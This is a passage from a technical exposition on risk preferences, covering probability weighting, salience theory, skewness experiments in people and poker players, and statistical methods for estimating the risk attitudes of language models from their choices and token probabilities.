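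An agent may also value a gamble differently when asked for a price than when offered a choice. If it values a 1% chance of 1,000 by comparing it with having nothing, only the win stands out, and the gamble is worth about 14 to it. If it compares the gamble with a sure 10, getting nothing is slightly more salient than winning, and the value falls to about 7. The second result is sensitive to θ, because any value above about 0.2 makes the win more salient again.

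The clearest difference involves the correlation between the two options' payoffs. In the example below, one ball drawn from a hundred determines both payoffs, and the experimenter can arrange option B in two ways.

| Ball drawn | Option A | Option B, first version | Option B, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–36 | 46 | 39 | 14 |
| 37–64 | 21 | 39 | 39 |
| 65–100 | 21 | 14 | 39 |

A and both versions of B have mean 30 and standard deviation 12, but A's skewness is +0.58 and B's is −0.58. Rank-dependent utility does not depend on which payoffs of A and B occur together. With linear utility and γ = 0.61, A is worth 29.7 and B 26.4 in both versions, so the theory always predicts a choice of A. Salience theory predicts a choice of B in the first version, where the starkest contrast is 21 from A against 39 from B, and of A in the second, where it is 46 from A against 14 from B.

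Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020), in *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, call one option skewed relative to another if the difference between their payoffs is right-skewed. By that definition, A is skewed relative to B only in the second version. In a laboratory experiment, they varied the correlation between lotteries while controlling for variance and found that relative skewness affected choices, as salience theory predicts. R and L would be a poor pair for this test because R is skewed relative to L whatever their correlation.

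### Is it rational to weight probabilities?

Tversky and Kahneman present their theory as a description of how people choose, with no claim that people ought to choose that way. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends weighting as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted expected utility has the same mathematical form as Quiggin's theory. A two-outcome gamble is worth

u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)]

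where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the agent's risk function.

Buchak argues that an agent's utilities describe what it wants and its probabilities describe what it believes, but neither determines how much weight it should give a chance of something better when taking that chance means a lower guaranteed minimum. Because the agent will receive one outcome and not the average, it may reasonably care about features of the whole gamble, such as its worst case or its spread. The risk function r represents the agent's attitude to these features. Two agents with the same wants and beliefs can have different risk functions without either making a mistake.

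Her usual example is a cautious agent with r(p) = p². With linear utility, it values R and L at 27.3 each and S at 25.5, so it is strongly risk-averse but indifferent between R and L. It values a 1% chance of 1,000 at only 0.1. Her formal conditions also permit an r that overweights small chances of large gains, so the defence can extend to a taste for long shots, but risk-weighting doesn't imply that taste.

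The main objection comes from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent prefers A to B, the axiom requires it to prefer a 34% chance of A to a 34% chance of B, provided that the remaining 66% leads to the same result either way. The argument for the axiom is that the choice makes no difference if the 66% event happens, and otherwise the agent gets whichever of A or B it chose, and it prefers A.

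Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that people's choices often violate this axiom. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of his problem, the first choice is between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure amount. The second choice removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Most people then choose the 33% chance of 2,500.

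An agent with linear utility and γ = 0.61 does the same. It values the gamble in the first choice at 2,221, less than 2,400. In the second choice, it values the chance of 2,500 at 836 and the chance of 2,400 at 815. Replacing the shared 2,400 moves that outcome from near the top of the ranking to the bottom, which changes the weights on all the others. Under the theory, independence holds only for gambles whose payoffs rank the possible situations in the same order.

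This can make the agent abandon its plans. Suppose a first stage ends the game with nothing 66% of the time. If the game continues, the agent chooses between a sure 2,400 and a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Before the first stage, the two plans are the same as the options in the second Allais choice, so the agent plans to gamble and would pay up to 21 to commit to it. If the game continues, the agent then values the gamble at only 2,105 and would pay up to 295 to get out of the commitment. If it makes both payments, it ends up with the sure 2,400 that it could have had for free.

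An agent that foresees the change can avoid paying twice by planning around its later preferences. One that can stick to a plan also avoids exploitation, by taking the gamble even though it now prefers the sure amount. The dispute is therefore about whether results in one branch may affect how much an agent cares about results in another. Buchak's view requires this, because her agent cares about the spread of results across branches. Her critics reply that a branch should no longer matter once it is closed, and that a rational plan should already reflect this.

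Experiments that put the shared outcome in plain view don't settle the matter, because their results differ. Bordalo and colleagues presented the Allais options in a table where both paid the shared amount in the same state. About 80% of subjects then made the same choice whatever the shared amount was, and Bordalo and colleagues take this as support for the intuition behind independence. But when Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a similar problem, with both options depending on the same change in the Dow Jones index, 53% violated the axiom.

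## Choices that separate skewness from risk aversion

A preference for R over L could come from the curvature of utility or from overweighting small chances. These two explanations lead to different decisions about other gambles, so several choices together can distinguish them.

### Five agents and four choices

The table shows what five agents would choose. The convex agent has utility x³, and the weighting agent has linear utility and the 1992 weighting function with γ = 0.61. Each payoff counts as a gain from zero and is the agent's whole wealth.

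| Agent | Sure 30 or R | Sure 30 or L | R or L | Sure 30 or S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Log utility | Sure 30 | Sure 30 | R | Sure 30 |
| Quadratic utility | Sure 30 | Sure 30 | Indifferent | Sure 30 |
| Convex utility | R | L | R | S |
| Probability weighting | R | Sure 30 | R | Sure 30 |

Only the convex agent chooses S over a sure 30; the log, quadratic and weighting agents all refuse the gamble. Replacing S with R separates the weighting agent from the log and quadratic agents, but no longer separates it from the convex agent.

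The choice between R and L separates the log agent from the quadratic agent, which doesn't care about skewness. But it doesn't separate the log, convex and weighting agents. All three choose R, although the log agent dislikes every risk, the convex agent likes every risk and the weighting agent likes only some.

For these five agents, the choice between a sure 30 and L gives no information beyond the choice between a sure 30 and S. It is informative if an agent underweights rare outcomes. For example, an agent with linear utility and γ = 1.2 values R at 29.0, S at 29.8 and L at 30.7, so it refuses R and S but takes L.

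An indifferent agent still has to choose, and an experimenter could mistake its choice for a preference. Small changes to the payoffs prevent this mistake. If the sure amount rises to 31, the expected-value maximiser refuses R, while the weighting agent, which values R at 32.6, still takes R. If both of L's payoffs rise by 1, the expected-value maximiser and the quadratic agent choose L over R, and the other three still choose R.

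### Fixed prizes and changing probabilities

A test can separate convex utility from probability weighting by keeping R's prizes of 57 and 27 and varying the chance of getting 57. At each chance, the agent chooses between the gamble and its expected value for sure.

| Chance of 57 | Sure amount offered | Gamble's value with utility x³ | Gamble's value with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
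| 50% | 42 | 46.8 | 39.6 |
| 90% | 54 | 55.2 | 48.4 |

The convex agent takes the gamble every time. The weighting agent takes it only when the chance of 57 is below about 34%.

A utility curve that is convex at low payoffs and concave at high ones could still produce the weighting agent's choices in this table. A pair of choices known as a common-ratio test rules out that explanation too:

- a sure 30, or a 50% chance of 57 and otherwise 3
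- a 2% chance of 30 and otherwise 3, or a 1% chance of 57 and otherwise 3

The second pair gives the agent a 2% chance of facing the first pair, and 3 otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser with a strict preference must therefore choose the same way in both, whatever its utility curve. The weighting agent does not. It takes the sure 30 in the first pair, because it values the gamble at 25.7. In the second, it values the 1% chance of 57 at 6.0 and the 2% chance of 30 at 5.2, so it goes for the larger prize. (Salience theory, with the values used in the previous section, predicts the same reversal, so the test doesn't show what kind of weighting is at work.)

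### Why a standard price list can't separate them

Many experiments measure risk aversion with a price list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002. Each of its ten rows offers a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both gambles in a row have the same chance of paying their higher prize, which is 10% in the first row and rises by ten points per row. A risk-neutral agent chooses the safer gamble in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one.

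In each row, the two gambles have the same skewness, because skewness depends only on the chance of the higher prize. The agent therefore never chooses between different degrees of skewness. Skewness does change from row to row, but so do the mean and variance. Between the first row and the fifth, the riskier gamble's variance rises from 1.27 to 3.52 and its skewness falls from 2.67 to zero.

The weighting agent and an agent that uses the true probabilities with the concave utility function x^0.7 each choose the safer gamble five times, and their answers match in all ten rows. Under the usual interpretation, both would count as slightly risk-averse, but only the weighting agent would take R over a sure 30.

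Human data also suggest that such lists reveal little about skewness preferences. Benuzzi and Ploner (2024), in *Skewness-seeking behavior and financial investments*, gave 180 people a Holt–Laury list and a set of investments with different skewness. The subjects generally sought positive skewness, but this tendency did not seem to correlate with their answers to the list.

### Changing skewness alone

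Ebert, in *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments* (2015), provides a way to build gambles for this purpose. An experimenter can choose any mean, variance and skewness, and exactly one two-outcome gamble has all three. For a skewness of k, the chance of the higher prize must be

p = ½ − k / (2√(4 + k²))

and the mean and variance then determine the prizes. A skewness of 2.67 gives p = 10%, as in R.

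This lets experimenters change variance and skewness independently, which is called an orthogonal design. For example, they could add versions of R, S and L with a standard deviation of 6. At the same odds as before, R would pay 48 or 28, S would pay 36 or 24, and L would pay 32 or 12. Comparing R with its narrower version shows how the agent responds to variance when skewness is fixed, while comparing R, S and L shows how it responds to skewness when variance is fixed.

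Kurtosis complicates the second comparison. In a two-outcome gamble, it always equals 1 plus the square of the skewness, so it is 8.1 for R and L but 1 for S. An experimenter who wants several levels of skewness at the same kurtosis needs gambles with at least three outcomes.

Ebert and Daniel Wiesen avoided the problem in a 2011 experiment by using eight pairs of gambles like R and L. The two gambles in each pair had the same mean, variance and kurtosis but opposite skewness. *Risk Taking with Left- and Right-Skewed Lotteries* (Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges, 2021) reports that subjects chose the right-skewed gamble 77% of the time. This shows that subjects tended to seek skewness, but not that they were prudent, because prudence requires preferring the right-skewed gamble even when kurtosis differs.

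The coin-toss example from the section on utility can be turned into a stricter test. The agent has 36 and must assign a sure loss of 12 and a fair bet to the sides of a coin, either together on one side or on opposite sides. In the stricter version, the bet wins 36 with probability 10% and otherwise loses 4, which gives it the same mean and variance as the original bet that wins or loses 12. Putting the loss and the bet on opposite sides now gives a skewness of 3.2 and a kurtosis of 13.4, compared with 0.9 and 3.9 for putting them together. A prudent agent still keeps them apart, but an agent that likes skewness and dislikes extreme payoffs might put them together, even though it chooses R over L.

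The subjects in Ebert's later work behaved much like the weighting agent. Bougherara and colleagues report that most refused symmetric risks but accepted right-skewed ones. They responded more to the direction of skewness than to its size, and showed no preference for the more skewed of two right-skewed gambles.

In a 1970 study that Benuzzi and Ploner describe, Mao asked managers to choose between two investments with equal mean and variance. The managers split almost evenly when the investment was a small part of the company's resources. All of them chose the right-skewed investment when it represented the company's whole outcome. Utility curvature could explain this, because it matters most when the stakes are large relative to wealth. Weighting with linear utility would not, since it predicts the same choice at any scale.

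### Skewness seeking among poker players

The largest human benchmark is the online poker study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, which covers 4,450,585 choices by 83,219 players. Players who could swap their gamble for 99% of its expected value did so more often when the gamble was left-skewed.

When two players remain, they face gambles with equal variance and opposite skewness. Suppose the pot is $100 and one player has an 80% chance of winning it. Both gambles have a variance of 1,600, but the favourite's skewness is −1.5 and the underdog's is +1.5. Instead of gambling, the favourite can take a sure $79.20 and the underdog a sure $19.80.

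But the means differ too. As with racetrack bets, fixing the mean and variance of these gambles also fixes the skewness. The study's regressions separate the three by assuming that each has its own linear effect.

On that assumption, a one-standard-deviation rise in skewness, about 2.2, lowers the share of players who take the sure payment by 2.3 percentage points, or by 0.9 points if the regression also allows for loss aversion. A one-standard-deviation rise in variance changes the share by 0.04 points, which is not statistically significant.

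Inexperience doesn't explain the pattern. Players who had faced more than 421 such situations took the sure payment in 22.0% of left-skewed cases and 14.2% of right-skewed ones, a wider gap than among less experienced players. The effect was about five times larger among experienced players who lost money overall than among those who made a profit.

Still, players kept the gamble in 80% of left-skewed cases, where the weighting agent would have taken the sure payment. The 1% fee favours keeping the gamble, and so does the default, which continues play with the gamble if the player doesn't respond within 12 seconds. The study is therefore better evidence about the direction of the skewness effect than about how often people would accept a gamble at a fair price.

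### Why another experiment found skewness avoidance

Bougherara and colleagues found a different pattern in 2021 with an orthogonal design. They asked 210 people, mostly students, to value eight gambles with the same mean and kurtosis, two levels of variance and four levels of skewness. Each person chose between a gamble and a list of sure amounts running from its lowest payoff to its highest. These are the four gambles with the higher variance, in euros:

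| Gamble | 50% | 40% | 10% | Skewness | Average certainty equivalent | Midpoint of lowest and highest payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.96 | 7.26 | 10.74 | +0.105 | 4.03 | 3.89 |
| B | −1.83 | 9.28 | −2.98 | +0.397 | 2.95 | 3.15 |
| C | 7.96 | −2.26 | −5.74 | −0.105 | 2.39 | 1.11 |
| D | 6.83 | −4.28 | 7.98 | −0.397 | 3.28 | 1.85 |

Subjects valued A above B and D above C, so in both pairs they preferred the gamble with the lower skewness. The low-variance gambles produced the same result. When two gambles differed only in variance, subjects valued the higher-variance one significantly more in three of the four pairs. The study therefore describes the majority as skewness-avoiding risk takers.

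That description is too strong. A statistical model split the subjects into 117 who disliked variance and were indifferent to skewness, and 93 who liked variance and disliked skewness. Gambles A and C, which are mirror images like R and L, also gave the opposite result, with the right-skewed gamble worth €1.64 more on average.

Several features of the design could explain the conflict with the poker data. One is that the gambles were barely skewed. A two-outcome gamble with a skewness of 0.397 has a 40% chance of the higher prize, and even the weighting agent would rather take its mean for certain. The poker gambles were often far more skewed, and the gap between players was smallest when the odds were close to even.

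The rare outcome may also have affected choices more than the skewness did. The 10% outcome is the best one in A and D and the worst one in B and C. Subjects ranked A and D above B and C in every comparison, and the same pattern held for the four low-variance gambles. The researchers suggest that people overweighted the least likely outcome. But the weighting the researchers estimated from the same people's other choices is too mild to explain the difference in value between A and B. Their average estimates imply values of about €2.28 for A and €2.32 for B, while the observed values differ by more than a euro.

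The lists of sure amounts are another possible cause. Someone who tends to switch near the middle of a list will give a higher value to a gamble whose list has a higher midpoint. This tendency could explain why A beats B, D beats C and A beats C, but not why D beats B. The problem is worse for two-outcome gambles. An agent that always switched halfway would value R at 42 and L at 18, and so appear to love skewness while ignoring the odds. Using the same list for every gamble, or asking for a direct choice between R and L, prevents this.

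Bougherara and colleagues ran a similar design with 308 French adults in 2022 and found the opposite. Their gambles had a skewness of −0.8, 0 or 0.8, a mean of €75 and no losses. Raising skewness by 0.8 increased the average certainty equivalent by €4.72, while raising the variance from 400 to 1,024 reduced it by about €2.50. An orthogonal design therefore doesn't by itself lead people to avoid skewness.

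The change from mixed payoffs to gains may explain the reversal. The same paper cites an experiment by Bleichrodt and van Bruggen in which most people were risk-averse and prudent when they could only gain, but risk-loving and imprudent when they could only lose. But the stakes, the probabilities and the subject pool also changed between the two studies, so comparing them can't show which change caused the reversal.

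Utility curvature is too weak to explain the 2022 result. At the lower variance, subjects valued the right-skewed gamble €9.00 above the left-skewed one. Log utility predicts a gap of about 40 cents, even for someone with no other wealth. A tendency to choose the middle row of each list could also produce a gap in this direction, because the lists' midpoints differ by €16, but the researchers checked for this tendency and found none.

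The display format can also reverse the result. In a 2009 study by Vrecko and colleagues that Benuzzi and Ploner discuss, people sought skewness when they saw cumulative probabilities but avoided it when they saw a probability density curve. The density curve of a right-skewed investment peaks below the mean, so people who use the peak to estimate the mean will guess too low.

### Skewness as a preference or a by-product

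Finance researchers often model skewness as something people value directly. They score a gamble as its mean plus one coefficient times its variance and another times its skewness. In cumulative prospect theory, a taste for skewness instead results from the decision weights and the value function.

Two-outcome gambles are a poor way to tell these accounts apart. The mean, variance and skewness completely identify such a gamble, so a sufficiently flexible formula using those three numbers could reproduce any ranking of them. Gambles with more outcomes allow a sharper test. For example, a gamble that pays 48 with probability 12.5%, 30 with probability 75% and 12 with probability 12.5% has the same mean, variance and skewness as S. An agent that cares only about those three numbers is indifferent between the two, but the weighting agent prefers S, valuing it at 28.6 and the new gamble at 28.0.

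Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences?* (2019), compared the two accounts with each other and with expected utility, using six existing datasets. They fitted a model that estimates how many people each account describes best. For simple gambles with one or two outcomes, they found that some people followed prospect theory and others responded to mean, variance and skewness.

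For gambles with two or three outcomes, the model that best described people's choices depended on how they had learned the odds. When the experimenters stated the probabilities, prospect theory best described every participant. When people had to learn the probabilities by sampling outcomes, the model based on mean, variance and skewness did. Decision weights estimated from stated odds may therefore poorly predict what the same people choose when they have only seen the outcomes.

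## Inferring risk preferences from an AI system's behaviour

Anyone studying an AI system has to infer its preferences from its choices, the reverse of the previous sections, which predicted choices from known preferences. Economists do this by fitting a model of choice with a parameter for each thing they want to measure. An AI system may give different answers to the same question, so the model also needs a parameter for choice noise, the variation that doesn't reflect how the agent values the options.

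### From choices to parameters

Suppose an experimenter offers an agent a series of choices between a two-outcome gamble and a sure amount. Estimation then takes four steps:

1. Specify how the agent values a gamble. With utility x^α and the 1992 weighting function, the value is low^α + w(p) × (high^α − low^α). Here α sets the curvature, and γ, inside w, sets the weighting.
2. Add a rule that turns values into choice probabilities. The usual one is logistic: the agent takes the gamble with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/η)), where D is the gamble's value minus the sure amount's value and η is the scale of the noise.
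3. Multiply the probabilities that this rule gives to all the recorded choices. The product is the likelihood.
4. Find the α, γ and η that make the likelihood as large as possible.

When η is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the option it values more, but as η becomes very large, its probability of choosing each option approaches one half.

Suppose a model takes R over a sure 31 in 14 of 20 independent trials. With the noise parameter η fixed at 2, the weighting agent from the previous section (linear utility, γ = 0.61) would take R 69% of the time, and an expected-value maximiser would take it 38% of the time. The weighting agent is then about 70 times as likely as the expected-value maximiser to produce this record. If each agent instead has whatever η fits best, the expected-value maximiser chooses nearly at random, taking R almost half the time, and the ratio falls to about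 5. The noise therefore has to be estimated along with the preferences.

### What the gambles must vary

More data doesn't help if the gambles are too alike. The table shows the certainty equivalents for two agents, one with utility x^0.88 and γ = 0.61, and another with utility x^0.704 that uses the true probabilities.

| Gamble | x^0.88, γ = 0.61 | x^0.704, true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
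| 50% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 374 | 374 |
| S (39 or 21 at even odds) | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| 1% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 37 | 1.4 |

When the lower prize is zero, the certainty equivalent is the higher prize times w(p)^(1/α), so changing the higher prize can't separate the curvature parameter α from the probability weight w(p). Raising the lower prize can, because curvature matters less when the two payoffs are close together, while a distorted weight still shifts the certainty equivalent by the same fraction of the gap. Changing the probability also works, and curvature and weighting then predict very different certainty equivalents for the long shot.

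To estimate η, the experimenter needs to offer sure amounts close to the agent's point of indifference, where its answers vary. An agent that always takes the gamble over a sure 1 and never takes it over a sure 1,000 could have almost any amount of logistic noise.

Loss aversion can also be confused with lower noise. A loss-aversion parameter multiplies the value of every loss by the same number. If a gamble contains only losses, this multiplies the whole difference D, which has the same effect as reducing the noise. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran into this problem when they fitted prospect theory to the choices of 20 language models. In their main analysis, they estimated separate noise parameters for gains and losses instead of a loss-aversion parameter.

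The fitting procedure returns parameter estimates even if the choice model is wrong. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports loss-aversion estimates at the edge of the permitted range for two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and treats these estimates as a sign of irregular choices rather than a stable preference. It's therefore worth checking how well a choice model predicts choices before interpreting its parameters.

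### Reading preferences from token probabilities

With people, the noise in step 2 is an assumption. For a language model that answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word), part of the noise is known exactly. The language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks token i with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the token's logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

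Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the random utility model economists have used since the 1970s. In that model, a person adds a random shock to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. So sampling a token is equivalent to adding τ times a Gumbel shock to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. The logits serve as the utilities, and anyone can read them directly in a model whose weights are public.

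The equivalence holds for any logits, including those of a model that tends to choose the option labelled B regardless of the payoffs. Empirical tests are therefore needed to establish whether the logits reflect a preference over gambles.

Buchanan and Foster's menus each offered two annual investment portfolios, described only by expected return and standard deviation. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The model had to reply A or B. They assumed that it values a portfolio at

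V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. This is the expected value of a quadratic utility function. A further parameter, κ, converts differences in V into differences between logits, so a larger κ means more decisive choices.

For seven open models, the researchers recorded the logits for 680 menus, each shown in both orders. They averaged the two orders to remove any advantage of being listed first, then regressed the logit gap on the differences in μ and R. κ is the slope on μ, and β is minus the slope on R divided by κ. For five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they used 400 menus, again in both orders, asked each question 20 times, and estimated β and κ by maximum likelihood. In the main experiment, none of the twelve models reasoned before answering.

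The estimates of β were positive for all twelve models, which Buchanan and Foster describe as universal risk aversion. They ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B).

In a portfolio choice from their example prompt, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has 12% and 20%. An agent with this utility prefers B if β is below 7/419, or 0.0167, so all twelve models should lean towards B, the riskier option. How strongly they lean also depends on κ. The estimates imply that Google's Gemma 4 picks B more than 99.9% of the time and Ministral only 55% of the time. Most of that gap comes from Gemma 4 being 15 times as decisive, so counting only risky choices would exaggerate the difference in risk aversion.

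### Six consistency tests

Before estimating β, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices were consistent enough to treat as preferences. Each test produces an index from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the permitted labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
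| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Preferring X to Y and Y to Z implies preferring X to Z | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | A gradual change from a worse to a better portfolio passes a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

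The models recognised better portfolios and ranked them fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on things that should be irrelevant. In a single comparison, an independence score of 0.122 would mean that the useless third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

The poor reflexivity scores come from position bias. Several models put nearly all the probability on one label when both portfolios were the same. Buchanan and Foster say this has no economic consequence, since either answer leads to the same portfolio, but their appendix shows that the bias also affects choices between different portfolios. The open models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time when one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. Averaging the two orders removes this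 bias from the estimate of β, but a deployed agent usually sees its options in only one order.

Rewording the question also changed β. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the estimate was 0.0091 with the standard prompt and 0.00015 when the same portfolios appeared in a compact list. If the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 10% return rose from 20% to 30%, the return would have to rise to about 16% to compensate under the first estimate, but only to about 10.1% under the second. Gemma 4's estimates varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings. "Universal" risk aversion therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a single β describes some models much better than others.

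Letting four of the open models reason before answering increased their position bias. The estimate of β fell for two of them and rose for the other two.

### Why these menus can't show a skewness preference

R, S and L would all appear on such a menu as an expected return of 30% and a standard deviation of 9%. A model that favours long shots and one that avoids rare losses would be given the same text. The model may infer some distribution behind the numbers, perhaps a bell curve, but the experimenter doesn't know which and can't vary it. The assumed quadratic utility function couldn't capture a preference for skewness either, because its third derivative is zero.

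Quadratic utility also peaks. With Ministral's β, it starts to fall once the return exceeds about 44%, and a portfolio with a standard deviation of 55% could easily return more than that. The formula summarises how the models trade off two printed numbers, but it's a poor guide to how they would value a small chance of a very high return.

The method would also work for skewed gambles. An experimenter could state every payoff with its probability, read the logits as before, and add the difference in third central moments to the regression. Comparing R with L would give direct evidence.

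### Training a model towards a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), training its weights further to give it a particular β. For each menu, they calculated the logit gap that the target utility implied and penalised the model for deviating from it. They added penalties for position bias and for reacting to inferior options.

On new menus, a model trained towards β = 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and one trained towards 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but with their standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, the estimates are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the targets. The second difference is tiny in practice, at just over 1% of the target. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both models.

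This is good evidence that training can set how a model trades expected return against standard deviation in this format. The new menus again listed only those two numbers, so the result doesn't show how the trained models would choose between R and L.

### How coin flips can look like a taste for long shots

Choice noise is especially misleading for long shots. Suppose a risk-neutral agent compares a 1% chance of 1,000 with ten sure amounts, from 5 to 95 in steps of 10. The gamble's expected value is 10, so the agent should take it only over the 5. A common way to score such a list is to multiply the number of gamble choices by the step size. Here, one gamble choice gives the correct certainty equivalent of 10.

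Now suppose that 20% of the agent's answers are coin flips. It takes the gamble over the 5 with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and over each of the other nine amounts with probability 0.1. The expected number of gamble choices is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, so the apparent certainty equivalent is 18. The agent seems to treat a 1% chance as 1.8%, although it weights probabilities correctly whenever it isn't flipping a coin.

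The bias reverses for a near-certain gain. Consider an agent that chooses between a 99% chance of 1,000 and each of ten evenly spaced sure amounts from 905 to 995. It should prefer the gamble to the first nine, which gives a certainty equivalent of 990. With the coin flips, it takes the gamble an average of 9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 8.2 times, so its apparent certainty equivalent is 900 + 82 = 982. Together, the two results look like the inverse-S weighting that people show.

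In general, if a fraction ε of the answers are coin flips, the apparent certainty equivalent is

(1 − ε) × true value + ε × midpoint of the list

The midpoint is 50 for the long shot and 950 for the near-certain gain, so noise raises the first value and lowers the second.

Adding the usual logistic rule doesn't necessarily fix this. Under that rule, noise decreases as the options get further apart, but coin flips are just as common at 95 as at 15. The last column of the table gives the results of fitting a logistic curve, with a free certainty equivalent and noise scale, to the expected choice frequencies.

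| Gamble | True certainty equivalent | From counting choices | From a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 18 | −3 |
| 99% chance of 1,000 | 990 | 982 | 1,003 |

The logistic curve overcorrects so much that the long shot appears to have negative value. If the analyst didn't allow negative values, the estimate would be zero, the lowest value allowed. The same answers can therefore look like overweighting of a small chance or complete neglect of it, depending on how the analyst models noise.

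The remedy is to include both kinds of noise:

P(gamble) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × logistic probability

In the example, the agent still takes the gamble 10% of the time however large the sure amount gets, so ε is 20%. The agent switches from mostly gambling to mostly refusing between sure amounts of 5 and 15 in the first list and between 985 and 995 in the second, so the estimates return to about 10 and 990. An analyst who has only the counts can invert the formula above to get (18 − 0.2 × 50)/0.8 = 10 and (982 − 0.2 × 950)/0.8 = 990. Questions with an obviously better option, such as a sure 20 against a sure 10, help to measure ε if the agent chooses at random as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

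Showing the options in both orders helps but is not enough. If the agent picks the first option regardless of what it is on 20% of questions, its apparent certainty equivalent for the long shot is 28 when the gamble comes first and 8 when it comes second. The average is 18, the same as if the agent had flipped a coin on those questions.

### When higher risk aversion predicts more gambling

Even without coin flips, the standard combination of expected utility and logistic noise has trouble with long shots. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) compares a sure 5 with a gamble that pays 60 with probability 10% and 1 otherwise. It assumes the utility function x^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. An agent without noise takes the gamble if ω is below 0.19 and the sure 5 otherwise.

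With logistic noise of scale 1, the probability of gambling falls as ω rises to 0.75, as it should, but rises again above that. An agent with ω = 0.32 gambles about 33% of the time, and so does one with ω = 2. An agent with ω = 10 gambles over 47% of the time. This happens because raising ω flattens the utility function at these payoffs, so the difference in utility between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same.

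An analyst who sees a model take this gamble a third of the time therefore can't tell mild from strong risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem arises for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank when an analyst combines independent noise with this utility function or with exponential utility. They solve it by putting the noise on ω itself, so that the agent's risk aversion varies a little from choice to choice. In data from 253 people, this raised the estimated ω from 0.66 to 0.75, and among the most risk-averse from 1.46 to 1.87.

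The difficulty remains even if we know that token sampling adds noise to logits, because the logits may not be proportional to this particular utility function. Buchanan and Foster avoid it with their formula for V, in which the difference in V between two portfolios changes steadily with β. For choices between a gamble and a sure amount, researchers can also avoid it by applying the noise to the difference between the gamble's certainty equivalent and the sure amount, since a certainty equivalent always falls as risk aversion rises.

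### Unknown beliefs and unknown goals

All these methods assume that the agent accepts the stated odds and wants the stated payoffs. If the agent overestimates a small chance, this appears in the fit as overweighting. Nobody states the odds for a deployed agent, so an observer needs separate evidence about what the agent expects.

Goals are harder still. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose a model always picks R over L. Several pairs fit perfectly:

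- It prefers R and chooses what it prefers.
- It prefers L and systematically chooses what it likes least.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that selects R.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't rule out the strange pairs. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, and the fixed rule can be simpler than either. They call this part of the argument semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. More observations don't help either, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. Choosing between them requires assumptions about the planner that behaviour alone can't supply.

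We need to know an agent's goals to judge whether a choice was a mistake, or to predict what the agent would do if it became better at pursuing them. We don't need to know them just to predict its next choice between similar gambles. Economists' assumption that an agent wants more money and pursues it imperfectly is reasonable for people in a laboratory. It is less secure for a language model, which never receives the dollar amounts it sees in a question, and which training may have taught to give answers that users approve of.

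Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its actions, but much remains uncertain even when the planner is known. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study a planner with logistic noise, like the one in step 2. Its behaviour reveals how it ranks all possible courses of action in the environment where it was observed, but not necessarily how it would rank them if the probabilities of the outcomes changed.

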